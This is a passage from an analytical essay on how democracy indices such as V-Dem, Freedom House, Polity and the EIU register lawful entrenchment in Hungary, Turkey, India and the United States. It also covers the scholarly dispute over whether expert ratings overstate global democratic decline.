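V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with perfect checks on the executive (an LCI of 1) but only a minimal electoral democracy (an EDI of 0.5) would score exactly 0.5. With those values, the formula gives 0.5 only if 0.5 raised to the exponent equals one third, which makes the exponent 1.585.

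Suppose a government leaves elections and the press alone but weakens parliament and the courts. The EDI stays at 0.80, and 0.80^1.585 is 0.702. Judicial and legislative constraints each fall from 0.90 to 0.45 while civil liberties stay at 0.90, so the LCI falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

| Part of the formula | LCI at 0.90 | LCI at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × 0.702 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 × LCI | 0.225 | 0.150 |
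| 0.5 × 0.702 × LCI | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| **LDI** | **0.72** | **0.54** |

A fall of 0.18 is very large. V-Dem reports that the United States dropped by the same amount in 2025, more than any other country that year. So the LDI can fall in response to an attack on checks and balances, if the experts see one.

Now suppose the new tax officials are so biased that the experts lower their rating of the country's administration from one of the best in the data to average, a fall of two standard deviations, but change no other rating. By a rough calculation, the index of equality before the law falls from 0.90 to 0.86, the LCI from 0.90 to 0.89, and the LDI from 0.72 to 0.71. In practice the experts would probably lower other ratings too, such as those for predictable enforcement and access to justice, and the scores would fall further. But the larger fall would then reflect damage that had spread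 well beyond the tax office.

Other forms of lawful entrenchment affect different parts of the LDI.

| What the government does | Nearest V-Dem item | Index it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints loyalists to career posts | Criteria for appointments | None |
| Enforces rules selectively | Impartial public administration | LCI |
| Disables auditors or prosecutors | Executive oversight | LCI |
| Fills the top court with allies | High court independence | LCI |
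| Pressures broadcasters through their regulator | Media bias, media self-censorship | EDI |
| Takes over the election commission | Autonomy of the election commission | EDI |

The item on the high court may miss the influence a government gains by appointing judges who already agree with it. V-Dem asks how often the court merely reflects the government's wishes regardless of the court's sincere view of the law, and these judges may be sincere. V-Dem asks separately about court packing and purges of judges, but the LCI does not include those answers.

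### When a decline becomes an episode

Researchers who study or forecast democratic decline often need to classify a country as in decline or not. V-Dem's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, a dataset and software package, does this by applying fixed rules to the EDI. It marks periods of democratization and periods of autocratization, meaning a substantial decline in a country's democratic qualities from any starting level.

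According to V-Dem's *ERT Codebook*, a potential episode of autocratization begins when the EDI falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It becomes an actual episode only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends if the EDI rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over several years, or if it stops falling for about five years.

In the example of the weakened parliament and courts, the LDI fell by 0.18 and the EDI did not change, so the case would not count as an episode under the ERT rules. Users can set lower thresholds in the software, but that would not help here because the change in the EDI was zero.

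The rules can also be slow to detect an episode when the EDI does move. A country that loses 0.02 a year reaches a total loss of 0.10 only in the fifth year. The dataset then dates the episode back to the first year, which is useful for historical research, but nobody could have identified it from the data before the fifth year.

There are decent reasons to use the EDI. V-Dem regards elections as the core of every kind of democracy. Healthy democracies also differ a good deal in how much power they give their courts, so an episode rule built on the LDI might mistake some ordinary disputes over judges for the start of autocracy. Governments that attack the courts also tend to go after critical media, which lowers the EDI. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that freedom of expression in the United States fell to its lowest level in sixty years in 2025, and it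 counts the country as autocratizing. The ERT rules are most likely to miss a government that takes over the administration and the courts but leaves critics free to complain.

### Scores that wait for the next election

V-Dem asks most of its election questions only when a country holds a national election. These questions cover topics such as the accuracy of the voter roll, vote buying and government intimidation. Between elections, V-Dem repeats the last score for clean elections, which is reasonable because experts can't say whether an election was fair before it happens. But incumbents usually change the rules between elections, and this score can't reflect those changes until the next one.

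Fidesz passed its new election law in December 2011. V-Dem keeps its election ratings until the next national vote, so Hungary's score for clean elections still rested on the vote of April 2010, held before Fidesz came to power, and no new ratings could replace it until April 2014. In India, the revision that removed millions of names from Bihar's voter roll came in 2025, a year after a national election, and the next such election is not due until 2029. The suffrage index would not reflect the removals either, because it measures who has the legal right to vote and leaves out restrictions in practice.

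The rule also affects how to read V-Dem's finding, reported by Nord and colleagues, that the electoral components of American democracy remained stable in 2025. The country held no national election that year, so most of the clean elections score was copied from 2024. The stability may be real, but the 2025 data are weak evidence for it. Experts had a new election to rate in the midterms of November 3, 2026. But V-Dem weights scores by days, so the new ratings will make up only about 16 percent of the clean elections score for 2026. The 2027 data, which V-Dem would normally publish in March 2028, will be the first to show the full effect.

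Between elections, the EDI can change mainly through freedom of expression and freedom of association. For the country with an EDI of 0.80 and scores of 0.88 on both, the 0.10 fall that makes an episode would require both scores to drop to about 0.78, or expression alone to drop to about 0.68.

### Other indices

Other organizations rate democracies by simpler methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) lists V-Dem's scores alongside those of Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, which suggests that Congress does not rely on a single index.

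Freedom House scores countries out of 100 on 25 questions worth up to four points each. Its analysts propose scores and defend them at meetings with outside advisers until the group agrees. One question covers judicial independence, and another covers due process, including whether prosecutors are free from political control. No question is devoted to the civil service. Freedom House normally changes a score only if an event that year justifies it, though it occasionally records a gradual change without one. This keeps scores from shifting with analysts' impressions, but it captures coups better than a long series of small administrative steps. If political control of prosecutors lowers the due process score by one point, the country's total also falls by one point out of 100.

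Polity's own coders follow written rules to assess how a country chooses its chief executive, how far institutions constrain that person and how openly groups compete for power. A single rating covers all constraints on the executive, including those from legislatures and courts, with no separate items for prosecutors, regulators or officials. Polity's full yearly dataset stops in 2018.

The EIU, a research company in the same group as *The Economist*, uses 60 questions, which its own analysts answer with some help from opinion polls. Most answers score 0, 0.5 or 1. The EIU asks about checks and balances and judicial independence, and its index is the only one of these whose score depends directly on a question about the civil service as an institution. But the question is whether the civil service can carry out the government's policies. A president who replaced reluctant officials with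 competent loyalists would not lower the country's score on this question and might raise it. The EIU has a good reason to ask it, because elections mean little if officials ignore the winners. This is also the White House's main argument for making officials easier to fire.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, surveys hundreds of colleagues and a sample of the public several times a year. The academics rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and judge how well the country meets about thirty principles. Some of these directly concern the tools of lawful entrenchment. One is that the government does not use its agencies to monitor, attack or punish political opponents, and another is that investigations of public officials are free from political interference.

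| Index | Who rates | How often | Nearest items on prosecutors, regulators and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | About five experts per question, reconciled by a model | Yearly | Impartial administration, executive oversight |
| Freedom House | Analysts and advisers, by agreement | Yearly | Due process, including independent prosecutors |
| Polity | The project's own coders | Yearly until 2018 | One rating for all constraints on the executive |
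| EIU | Its own analysts, plus opinion polls | Yearly | Checks and balances, capability of the civil service |
| Bright Line Watch | Hundreds of political scientists and a public sample | Several times a year | Political use of agencies, interference in investigations |

None of the four international indices has an item for regulators as such. If a regulator pressures broadcasters, the effect may show up under media freedom, but a regulator that delays permits for an opposition donor's factory has no obvious place in the scores. Bright Line Watch's question about the use of agencies against opponents would cover both cases. It would be the most useful question to ask in Turkey, India or Hungary, but Bright Line Watch surveys only the United States. It also doesn't adjust its ratings for strict and lenient experts, as V-Dem does, so a shift in the average may partly reflect which experts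 answered that month.

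## When the indices registered lawful entrenchment, and how late

Kim Lane Scheppele's article *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013) gives a reason to expect democracy indices to react late to lawful entrenchment, or not at all. It criticizes governance checklists, which list the institutions that a well-run country should have. A checklist assesses institutions one at a time and passes each one that resembles something in a respected democracy. A government can therefore pass every item even if its institutions, which each work well elsewhere, do harm in combination. One of Scheppele's examples is the German constitution of 1919, which let the president dissolve a deadlocked parliament and rule by emergency decree. Parliament could revoke a decree, but not after the president had dissolved it.

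Hungary's 2011 election law is a modern example. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* traces parts of it to Germany and Italy. German law let the size of a district differ from the average by up to 25 percent, although the Venice Commission recommends no more than 10. By her count, Hungary's new districts also varied by up to 25 percent, although Hungary's own law requires parliament to redraw them at 20 percent. Unequal districts do little harm in Germany, where half the seats come from party lists and a party that wins extra districts gets fewer list seats. Hungary has no such correction, so a party that gained from unequal districts kept the gain. Winner compensation, which Hungary took from Italy, then gave the same party extra list seats. Together, these rules produced one of the least proportional systems in Europe. Someone who checked the law item by item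 would find a German rule and an Italian rule, but not their combined effect.

The enlargement of Hungary's Constitutional Court was ambiguous in a similar way, because Fidesz also gave the court a new kind of case, complaints from individuals who say the state has violated their rights. Such complaints arrive in large numbers, so the court could plausibly claim to need more judges. Turkey had made a similar pair of changes a year earlier. Scheppele argues that the pairing confused critics, who could not tell whether the government was packing the court or strengthening it.

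One weakness of the Frankenstate argument is that every constitution borrows from others, so a critic can call any mixture monstrous. A critic can tell a harmful mixture from a harmless one by seeing how the whole works in practice, but that takes time. The argument also applies to some indices more than others. V-Dem mostly asks experts how institutions behave, which partly answers Scheppele, whereas Polity concentrates on the structure of authority. But the LDI leaves out V-Dem's data on electoral systems, so an expert who thought Hungary's formula for turning votes into seats was unfair could lower the score mainly by judging the election less free and fair overall. If Scheppele is right, Polity should have reacted least to Hungary, and V-Dem more, but with a delay.

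### Hungary, Turkey and India

The table lists scores by the year they describe. Freedom House and V-Dem publish theirs early in the following year. The V-Dem scores are rounded to one decimal because later editions often change the second decimal.

| Country | V-Dem LDI (0 to 1): 2010, 2020 | Freedom House (0 to 100): 2014, 2016, 2018, 2020, 2024 | Polity (-10 to 10): 2013, 2014, 2016, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
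| Hungary | 0.7, 0.4 | 82, 76, 70, 69, 65 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Turkey | 0.4, 0.1 | 55, 38, 31, 32, 33 | 9, 3, -4, -4 |
| India | 0.6, 0.3 | 77, 77, 75, 67, 63 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |

Polity reacted least to Hungary. In 2018, eight years after Fidesz took power, it still gave the country a perfect score. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the project re-examines its recent scores every year and may revise them, so its coders had several chances to lower Hungary's.

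Governments and journalists often pay more attention to a country's category than to its score. The next table compares the years of the main legal changes with the years when each index moved the country to a worse category.

| Country | Main legal steps | V-Dem: became an electoral autocracy | Freedom House: fell a category | Polity: left the democratic range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010–13: court rules, media law, constitution, election law | 2018, first reported in March 2020 | 2018, reported in February 2019 (Free to Partly Free) | Not by 2018 |
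| Turkey | 2010: judicial appointments; 2014: judicial council; 2017: executive presidency | About 2014, reported later | 2017, reported in January 2018 (Partly Free to Not Free) | 2014 |
| India | 2017: anonymous party donations; 2019: terrorism law; 2020: foreign funding of civic groups | 2017, first reported in March 2021 | 2020, reported in March 2021 (Free to Partly Free) | Not by 2018 |

Hungary adopted its new constitution in April 2011. Freedom House moved the country out of its top category almost eight years later, and V-Dem announced that it was no longer a democracy almost nine years later. Smaller warnings came sooner. The Bertelsmann foundation's index began classifying Hungary as a defective democracy in 2014. In 2015, a separate Freedom House survey of post-communist countries lowered it from a "consolidated" to a "partially consolidated" democracy, the first such downgrade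 for any country, according to Scheppele. Hungary's main Freedom House score fell most after the 2014 election, the first under the new election law, by which time parliament had passed most of the important laws.

An index can be right to change a country's category late. In 2012 Hungary had a new constitution that the opposition had not agreed to, but it also had a critical press and an opposition that could have won in 2014 if it had united. Calling it an autocracy then would have been premature. The delay still matters because by the time the category changed, the people who might have used the warning could do much less. Voters could have voted against the party that wrote the election law in 2014, and the European Union could have withheld money before Fidesz had finished remaking the courts.

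Turkey has examples of both a long delay and almost no delay. In September 2010 voters approved constitutional changes that enlarged the Constitutional Court and the council that appoints judges. The package also weakened the army's legal privileges, and the European Commission welcomed it as a step in the right direction. Polity gave Turkey a 9 for 2013, higher than a decade earlier, probably because the army, which had overthrown several governments, had lost much of its influence. If so, the improvement was real, but the same package also helped Erdoğan's party gain control of the courts.

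After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government declared an emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of judges. Freedom House cut the country's score by 15 points for that year. BTI (2018), the Bertelsmann foundation's index, recorded a fall of 1.70 points on a ten-point scale between February 2015 and January 2017, the largest of the thirteen significant declines it found.

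The delay is harder to measure for India, which had no equivalent of Hungary's new constitution. Much of the alleged decline concerns pressure on journalists and civic groups under laws that already existed. India's Freedom House score stayed at 77 until 2017, then fell by ten points in three years. In March 2021, Freedom House and V-Dem moved India to a worse category within days of each other. The government called the Freedom House report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced" and correctly pointed out that opposition parties governed many states after elections run by an independent commission.

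### Dates that move

Because V-Dem recalculates past scores, the date of a decline depends on the edition. Its 2021 report put India's highest LDI score, 0.57, in 2013, the year before Modi took office. The 2026 report by Nord and colleagues starts India's autocratization in 2009, when Congress governed, and puts the total fall since then at 0.309. The earlier date may be partly because an episode can begin with a very small decline, and most of the fall still came under Modi. But the choice of edition affects who gets the blame, since Modi's critics can accurately cite the 2021 report and his defenders the 2026 one.

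The recalculation also makes V-Dem look quicker than it was. Its current data show Hungary's LDI falling from 2010, but V-Dem published its first annual report only in 2017. The introduction to the V-Dem Institute's *2018 Democracy Report* named six key countries with "disquieting trends", including India, Turkey, Poland and the United States. Hungary was not among them, though the list gave only examples and Hungary is a small country. The V-Dem Institute (2019) counted Hungary among 24 autocratizing countries.

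Experts who rated 2011 several years later knew what had happened since. In 2011 a cautious specialist might have believed the government's explanation for enlarging the court, but by 2018 few would have. This hindsight probably makes the scores more accurate as history, but it makes them poor evidence of what an index could have detected at the time. Freedom House normally doesn't revise its old scores, so they are a better record of what outsiders could have known.

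### The United States

The LDI for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179, and that V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over fifty years. They say a comparable fall took Orbán more than four years, Serbia's president Aleksandar Vučić eight, and Modi and Erdoğan about a decade.

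V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, has said that Trump did all this in one year, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). That slightly overstates the speed, because V-Dem starts the American episode in 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the LDI fell by 0.04. The other 0.18 came in 2025. Nord and colleagues think the 2024 fall probably reflects events such as Trump's campaign threats against broadcasters' licenses. If so, experts lowered the country's score partly because of a challenger's behavior, which is a reasonable concern but not entrenchment by an incumbent. Even so, the 2025 fall alone was much faster than the decline under any of the other four leaders.

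| V-Dem component | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The electoral components stayed stable, as expected in a year without a national election. The largest fall was in legislative constraints. Experts' rating of whether Congress would investigate the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 out of 4, and their rating of whether other bodies, such as prosecutors and auditors, would do so fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

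V-Dem rates 2025 as the lowest point for legislative constraints in more than a hundred years. A defender of the administration could reply that Republicans control both chambers and agree with the president, so they have little reason to investigate him. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because one party has often controlled the presidency and both chambers in the past century.

By a rough calculation with V-Dem's formula, less than half of the fall came from lawful entrenchment in the narrow sense, meaning the weakening of Congress, the auditors and the civil service. The falls in the first three rows of the table would by themselves have taken the LDI from 0.79 to about 0.70. The remaining fall, to 0.57, came through the EDI, mostly from lower scores for freedom of expression. Trump sued newspapers, the White House chose which reporters could cover him, and the Pentagon told journalists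 to publish only authorized information.

Other ratings differ from V-Dem's in timing and direction. Bright Line Watch's political scientists rated American democracy 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election and 55 in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. V-Dem published its figures for the same events in March 2026. V-Dem recorded its fall of 0.04 for 2024, while Freedom House raised the United States from 83 to 84 that year and the EIU's *Democracy Index* kept it at 7.85 out of 10.

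Differences in method explain much of this. Freedom House reacts to events, and in 2024 the governing party lost an election and handed over power without trouble. The EIU's coarse scale often misses a slight worsening. V-Dem's experts can lower their ratings a little because the atmosphere has changed, so the LDI is quicker to fall, but critics can more easily claim that it reflects the experts' mood.

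### What voters notice

In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, the political scientists Erin Hern and Marc Jacob examine whether voters punish leaders who undermine democracy. They sort V-Dem's indicators by how easily an ordinary citizen would recognize the conduct as undemocratic. Their high-visibility index has 11 indicators, including political killings, torture, harassment of journalists, internet shutdowns and purges of judges. The low-visibility index has 23, including court packing, media bias, the accuracy of the voter roll and the legislature's power to question officials. They compare each country's scores with its own past, so that a country with a long history of repression does not automatically count as extreme.

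The study also covered 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party sought re-election during a period of democratic decline. Incumbents lost 30 of them, including 22 of 54 (41 percent) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16 percent) in autocracies.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the index of high-visibility repression was associated with a 10-point higher probability of losing an election, and a 15-point higher probability in democracies. The same increase in the low-visibility index was associated with a 3-point higher probability overall, which could easily be due to chance. The number of institutions under attack made no difference overall. The result for visible repression held after controlling for the economy and polarization, and no single election accounted for it.

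Hern and Jacob tested whether unpopular leaders turn to open repression because they are already losing. They found instead that leaders with higher approval ratings went on to use more visible methods. Hern (2025), in *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes*, had earlier found that voters in 98 competitive African elections removed autocratizing incumbents only when the autocratization was visible.

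In democracies, the low-visibility index was associated with a 10-point higher chance of defeat, two thirds as large as the estimate for visible repression. With only 54 elections, the low-visibility estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero or to show that voters ignore low-visibility acts.

The study also relies on V-Dem to decide which countries were declining, so a government that entrenched itself without a large enough fall in the EDI would not be in the sample. The low-visibility index measures acts that experts noticed, so it cannot show what happens when experts also miss them. Neither index includes V-Dem's items on impartial administration or civil service appointments, which come closest to measuring a takeover of the tax office.

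Still, the findings suggest how an incumbent might avoid punishment. For part of the study, Hern and Jacob classified individual acts in Freedom House's country reports by hand. They counted some acts, such as replacing judges, as subtle on a small scale but visible in large numbers. Dismissing 2,000 judges in a month would count as visible, while replacing them over ten years as they retired might not, though the courts could end up equally loyal. The slower method would also give experts fewer dramatic events to rate. If voters and experts both respond mainly to conspicuous acts, elections and indices will tend to fail in the same cases.

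### Fast, public acts and slow, technical ones

The indices registered several lawful or mostly lawful changes quickly. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of El Salvador's LDI decline between 2019 and 2021 to that of military coups. During that period, the assembly replaced the constitutional judges in one night. V-Dem classifies Mexico as an electoral autocracy from 2024, the year the country passed the law to elect all its judges and before anyone had voted for one. Both changes made headlines abroad, and they show that experts can notice lawful changes, at least when they are sudden.

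The indices eventually register administrative changes too. Impartial public administration is among the twenty V-Dem indicators that have fallen in the largest number of autocratizing countries, and it has improved more often than any other indicator in democratizing ones, in 12 out of 18. Experts therefore do revise their ratings of officials' conduct. But these counts cover the whole period since each country's episode began, sometimes more than a decade, so they do not show whether the ratings changed early or late. They also cover only countries that V-Dem had already identified as changing.

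The indices disagree most about countries where the change was gradual. For 2024, V-Dem classified India as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House rated it Partly Free with a score of 63, down four points since 2020. Over the same four years, the EIU raised India's score from 6.61 to 7.29 and called it a flawed democracy. The indices did not disagree in this way about Turkey after 2016. A sharp fall on several indices at once is therefore good evidence of democratic decline, but a steady score on one index is only weak evidence against it.

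## The dispute over whether experts see a decline that is not there

Democracy indices can miss lawful entrenchment, but they can also show a decline that is not there if experts have grown gloomier while governments have not grown worse. Nord and colleagues, who produce one of the indices, report that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level. But in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the American political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined facts that need little expert judgment and found hardly any sign of a decline.

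### What the observable indicators showed

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. Whether the ruling party lost usually meets this standard, unlike whether the election was free and fair. They concentrated on elections because leaders take over broadcasters and election commissions to keep winning. If many more leaders were succeeding at this, ruling parties should be losing less often.

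| Observable indicator | Trend across all countries |
|---|---|
| Ruling party lost the last election | More often until about 2000, then no clear change |
| Winner's share of votes or seats | Fell |
| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend, 2000–2018 |
| Journalists in jail | Rose from about 2000 |
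| Journalists murdered | Fell from about 2008 |

Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to stay in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes. The data end before El Salvador's judges cleared Bukele to run again.

Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into an index, which kept rising slowly after 2000 while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages slipped. When they weighted countries by population, their index fell from about 2018, but mostly because of India and China. They acknowledge that some democracies, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have declined, but they dispute the claim that democracy has declined in the world as a whole.

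The disputed global decline is small. The average EDI fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, which could have happened because experts everywhere became slightly stricter. Hungary's LDI fell by about 0.3 between 2010 and 2020, and a bias just big enough to explain the global decline would explain only a small part of that drop.

### Stricter experts or subtler leaders

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and observable facts, and they think both could be partly true.

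One possible explanation for the recorded decline is that experts have become stricter. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is always strict, but it assumes that strictness stays constant over time. If all the experts became stricter, the model would record a decline. Experts had reasons to change their standards. The *New York Times* used the terms "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" much more often in the 2010s, and its coverage focused on extreme cases such as Hungary. Many experts live in the United States and worried about democracy at home. The people most worried may also be the most willing to spend time rating countries. Little and Meng's most striking example comes from Polity, which cut the United States from 10 to 5 between 2016 and 2020. That gave it the same score as Somalia and Haiti, and a lower score than it had during racial segregation.

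The other explanation is Varol's, that leaders have moved to methods that are harder to see. Methods have changed. Little and Meng cite an estimate that elected leaders, rather than soldiers, caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90 percent of more recent ones. But a change of method does not mean that abuse has increased. If exposure had become more damaging to leaders, they should also have committed fewer abuses overall. And if they had become better at subtle abuses, they should be winning more elections by larger margins.

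Little and Meng therefore put the burden of proof on people who say the world is becoming less democratic. They call it "an extraordinary claim" that a major decline is happening only in ways that do not show up in observable facts. This seems right for a claim about the whole world, but it is a poor rule for judging a single country, where people can examine the laws and appointments directly and recognize a packed court without referring to a global trend.

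### Judgment inside the facts

Knutsen, Marquardt, Lindberg and seven other scholars connected with V-Dem replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), which argues that supposedly objective data also contain judgment. Little and Meng took many of their election facts from the NELDA dataset. When two people coded the same NELDA cases, they agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and only 58 percent on the worst item.

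A measure that people all score the same way can still be inaccurate. Everyone would agree on which countries have "democratic" in their names, but a measure based on names would count North Korea as a democracy. Governments can also learn what outsiders measure and adapt to it. Once researchers published a way to detect invented election results from patterns in their digits, cheats could start inventing numbers that looked more random.

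Knutsen and colleagues then checked Little and Meng's index against individual countries. China got a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, largely because it had term limits on paper and the index had data on only four of the twelve indicators. Turkey got its highest score for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they built the index only to summarize average trends and had warned against using it to score countries. But Knutsen and colleagues found that countries with missing data were more likely to be declining, so the averages may also leave out part of the decline. They measured that decline with V-Dem's own scores, which makes the argument somewhat circular.

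They also looked for signs of gloom in V-Dem's data:

- General pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere. From 2012 to 2022 the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100.
- Experts who had become stricter might go back and lower their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent revised any rating, and those who did showed no consistent direction.

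Neither test is decisive. A bias that followed the news would mostly affect countries in the news, such as Hungary and India. Experts who had become stricter could also rate recent years harshly without changing their old ratings. Little and Meng correctly reply that no test so far has addressed the possibility that all experts' standards shift over time.

### Predicting the experts from the facts

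Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), used observable facts more carefully. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' scores from 26 such facts, including parties' seat shares, changes of government and whether elections took place. They used only years before 2000 for training, when few people talked about backsliding, and then applied the model to later years. If the experts' judgments had changed but the facts had not, the predicted scores should not have fallen.

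| Average of 167 countries (0 to 1) | Peak | 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI, actual | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.037 |
| EDI, predicted from facts | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 | 0.011 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.060 |
| Freedom House, predicted from facts | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 | 0.011 |

The predicted scores also fell, but later and by much less than the actual scores. The difference is mostly within the model's margin of error for the EDI, but far outside it for Freedom House. Freedom House reworded questions and raised its number of analysts from 14 to 23 around 2006, which may explain why its scores diverged from the predictions then. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that "stasis" describes the world better than backsliding.

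Experts rated some countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey, as much less democratic than the observable facts suggested. This gap could arise because leaders entrenched themselves without abolishing elections, or because experts had read too much bad news about those countries. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations. It was trained on data from before 2000 to relate election results to democracy, so if leaders have since learned to get respectable results by unfair means, it will rate their countries too highly. When the researchers trained it on earlier data, it tracked the downturns of the interwar years and the 1970s well, but many governments in those periods abolished elections outright, which is easy to observe.

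Language models could in principle provide an outside check on expert ratings. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had two models answer V-Dem's questions. They mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other too generous. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated the exercise with other models, adds that V-Dem's ratings were public before the models were trained, so the models may agree with the experts partly because they memorized the ratings.

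### Testing the experts' mood

Researchers can use Bright Line Watch's surveys to compare more and less worried experts. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, found that political scientists who answered many of the surveys rated American democracy no lower than those who answered few. Heavy exposure to social media also made little difference. In October 2022, respondents who did not use Twitter rated American democracy 65 out of 100, compared with 68 for those who used it and 66 for those who regularly tweeted about democracy.

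In 2023 the group asked 544 political scientists about V-Dem. The 60 whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries scored 12 of 13 countries higher than the others did. Those who had taken part, or said they would, scored all 13 higher. The experts also rated the United States about 10 points higher than the public did. This is good evidence that V-Dem does not recruit the gloomiest political scientists, but the whole profession may still have become too gloomy, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. Their surveys also began only in 2017, after the supposed bias had set in.

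*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by V-Dem's own researchers, who added a short voluntary survey to the 2024 round of ratings. Of 1,681 eligible experts, 334 (20 percent) completed it. Of those who completed it, 88 percent thought democracy had declined globally over the past decade, and 68 percent expected it to decline over the next.

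The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experts to answer the question about the world first and the rest to start with questions about the country they knew best. If gloom about the world affects judgments of particular countries, experts who thought about the world first should rate the country they knew best lower. The researchers also asked whether restaurants there had improved, a judgment that news about democracy should not affect. They converted answers to a scale from 0 (a substantial decline over the decade) to 1 (a substantial improvement), with 0.5 meaning no change.

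| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on restaurant ratings was statistically significant, but the effect on democracy ratings was not. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep a general mood out of ratings in their own subject, but the data do not establish this. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so thinking about the world may have lowered both ratings by the same amount. The experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 on democracy ratings, though it would probably have detected one of 0.10. The reminder was also weak, since it told experts nothing new.

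The survey asked for immediate reactions, whereas V-Dem's questionnaire asks about specific matters and defines each answer. So the researchers also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings those experts had already given their countries for 2012 and 2023. The ratings followed experts' views of their own countries more closely than their views of the world. In a simulation, experts as pessimistic about the world as the real ones lowered the items in V-Dem's liberal democracy index by 0.03 over the period, while equally optimistic experts raised them by 0.04.

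Marquardt and colleagues call this effect small, and it is small next to Hungary's decline. But the real ratings also fell by only 0.03 on average, so experts with neutral views might have recorded almost no global decline. The comparison cannot show whether pessimism about the world lowered the ratings, because experts who see their own country declining may conclude from that evidence that the world is declining too.

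The researchers who tested V-Dem were members of it, and four fifths of the experts did not answer. But the researchers registered the main analyses in advance, got comments on the design from Little and Meng, and found no sign that the experts who answered had rated their countries differently from those who did not. The results make a large bias unlikely, but a bias as small as the global decline could still exist.

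### What hidden entrenchment should still reveal

No evidence could count against the theory of subtle tactics if falling indicators prove that leaders are undermining democracy and steady ones prove that they are doing it cleverly. To make the theory testable, its proponents have to say in advance what evidence of entrenchment they would expect to find.

If leaders have weakened people's rights, Little and Meng ask, "why are they not staying in power longer?" Weitzel and colleagues make a similar argument about the press. A government that has captured the media should do better at the next election. If it doesn't, perhaps people get their news elsewhere and the capture matters less than critics think.

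The demand is fair, but the global rate at which incumbents lose is a crude way to meet it. Suppose that 30 percent of ruling parties lose in a world of 170 countries, and that leaders in ten of these countries then make themselves unbeatable. Three of the ten would otherwise have lost, so the rate drops from 30 percent to about 28. That drop would be too small to detect in a noisy series, even though voters in ten democracies could no longer change their governments.

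A steady rate of defeat can also hide a change in which leaders survive. For example, 30 in 100 leaders might lose a fair election in one decade, and 40 in the next because the economy is worse. If ten of those 40 stay in office by tilting the rules, 30 lose in both decades. Little and Meng mention this possibility but know of no evidence for it. It could be tested by checking whether unpopular leaders now survive more often than unpopular leaders did in the past.

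Leaders may instead be trying to grab power as hard as critics fear, while voters stop many of them. The incumbents in Hern and Jacob's study lost 29 percent of their elections, close to the rate of about a third that Little and Meng cite for all incumbents in the 2000s.

Better traces are specific to the method and the country:

| If a government has | Outsiders should eventually find |
|---|---|
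| Tilted the election rules | Opponents needing more votes than the ruling party for the same seats |
| Captured the press | Advertising, licenses and airtime that follow an owner's loyalty |
| Prosecuted selectively | Cases that stall when the accused changes sides |
| Captured the courts | Sensitive cases going to the same few judges, and fewer rulings against the government |
| Become hard to remove | Victories despite scandals or recessions that used to cost parties power |

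Each of these could fail to appear. A critic who alleges that a government has captured the press should give up the claim if, years later, advertising still goes to hostile newspapers with large audiences. Little and Meng similarly suggest that experts collect facts such as the state's share of media ownership. Collecting them would cost more than a survey, and governments could refuse to release the records.

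### Hungary's 2026 election as a test

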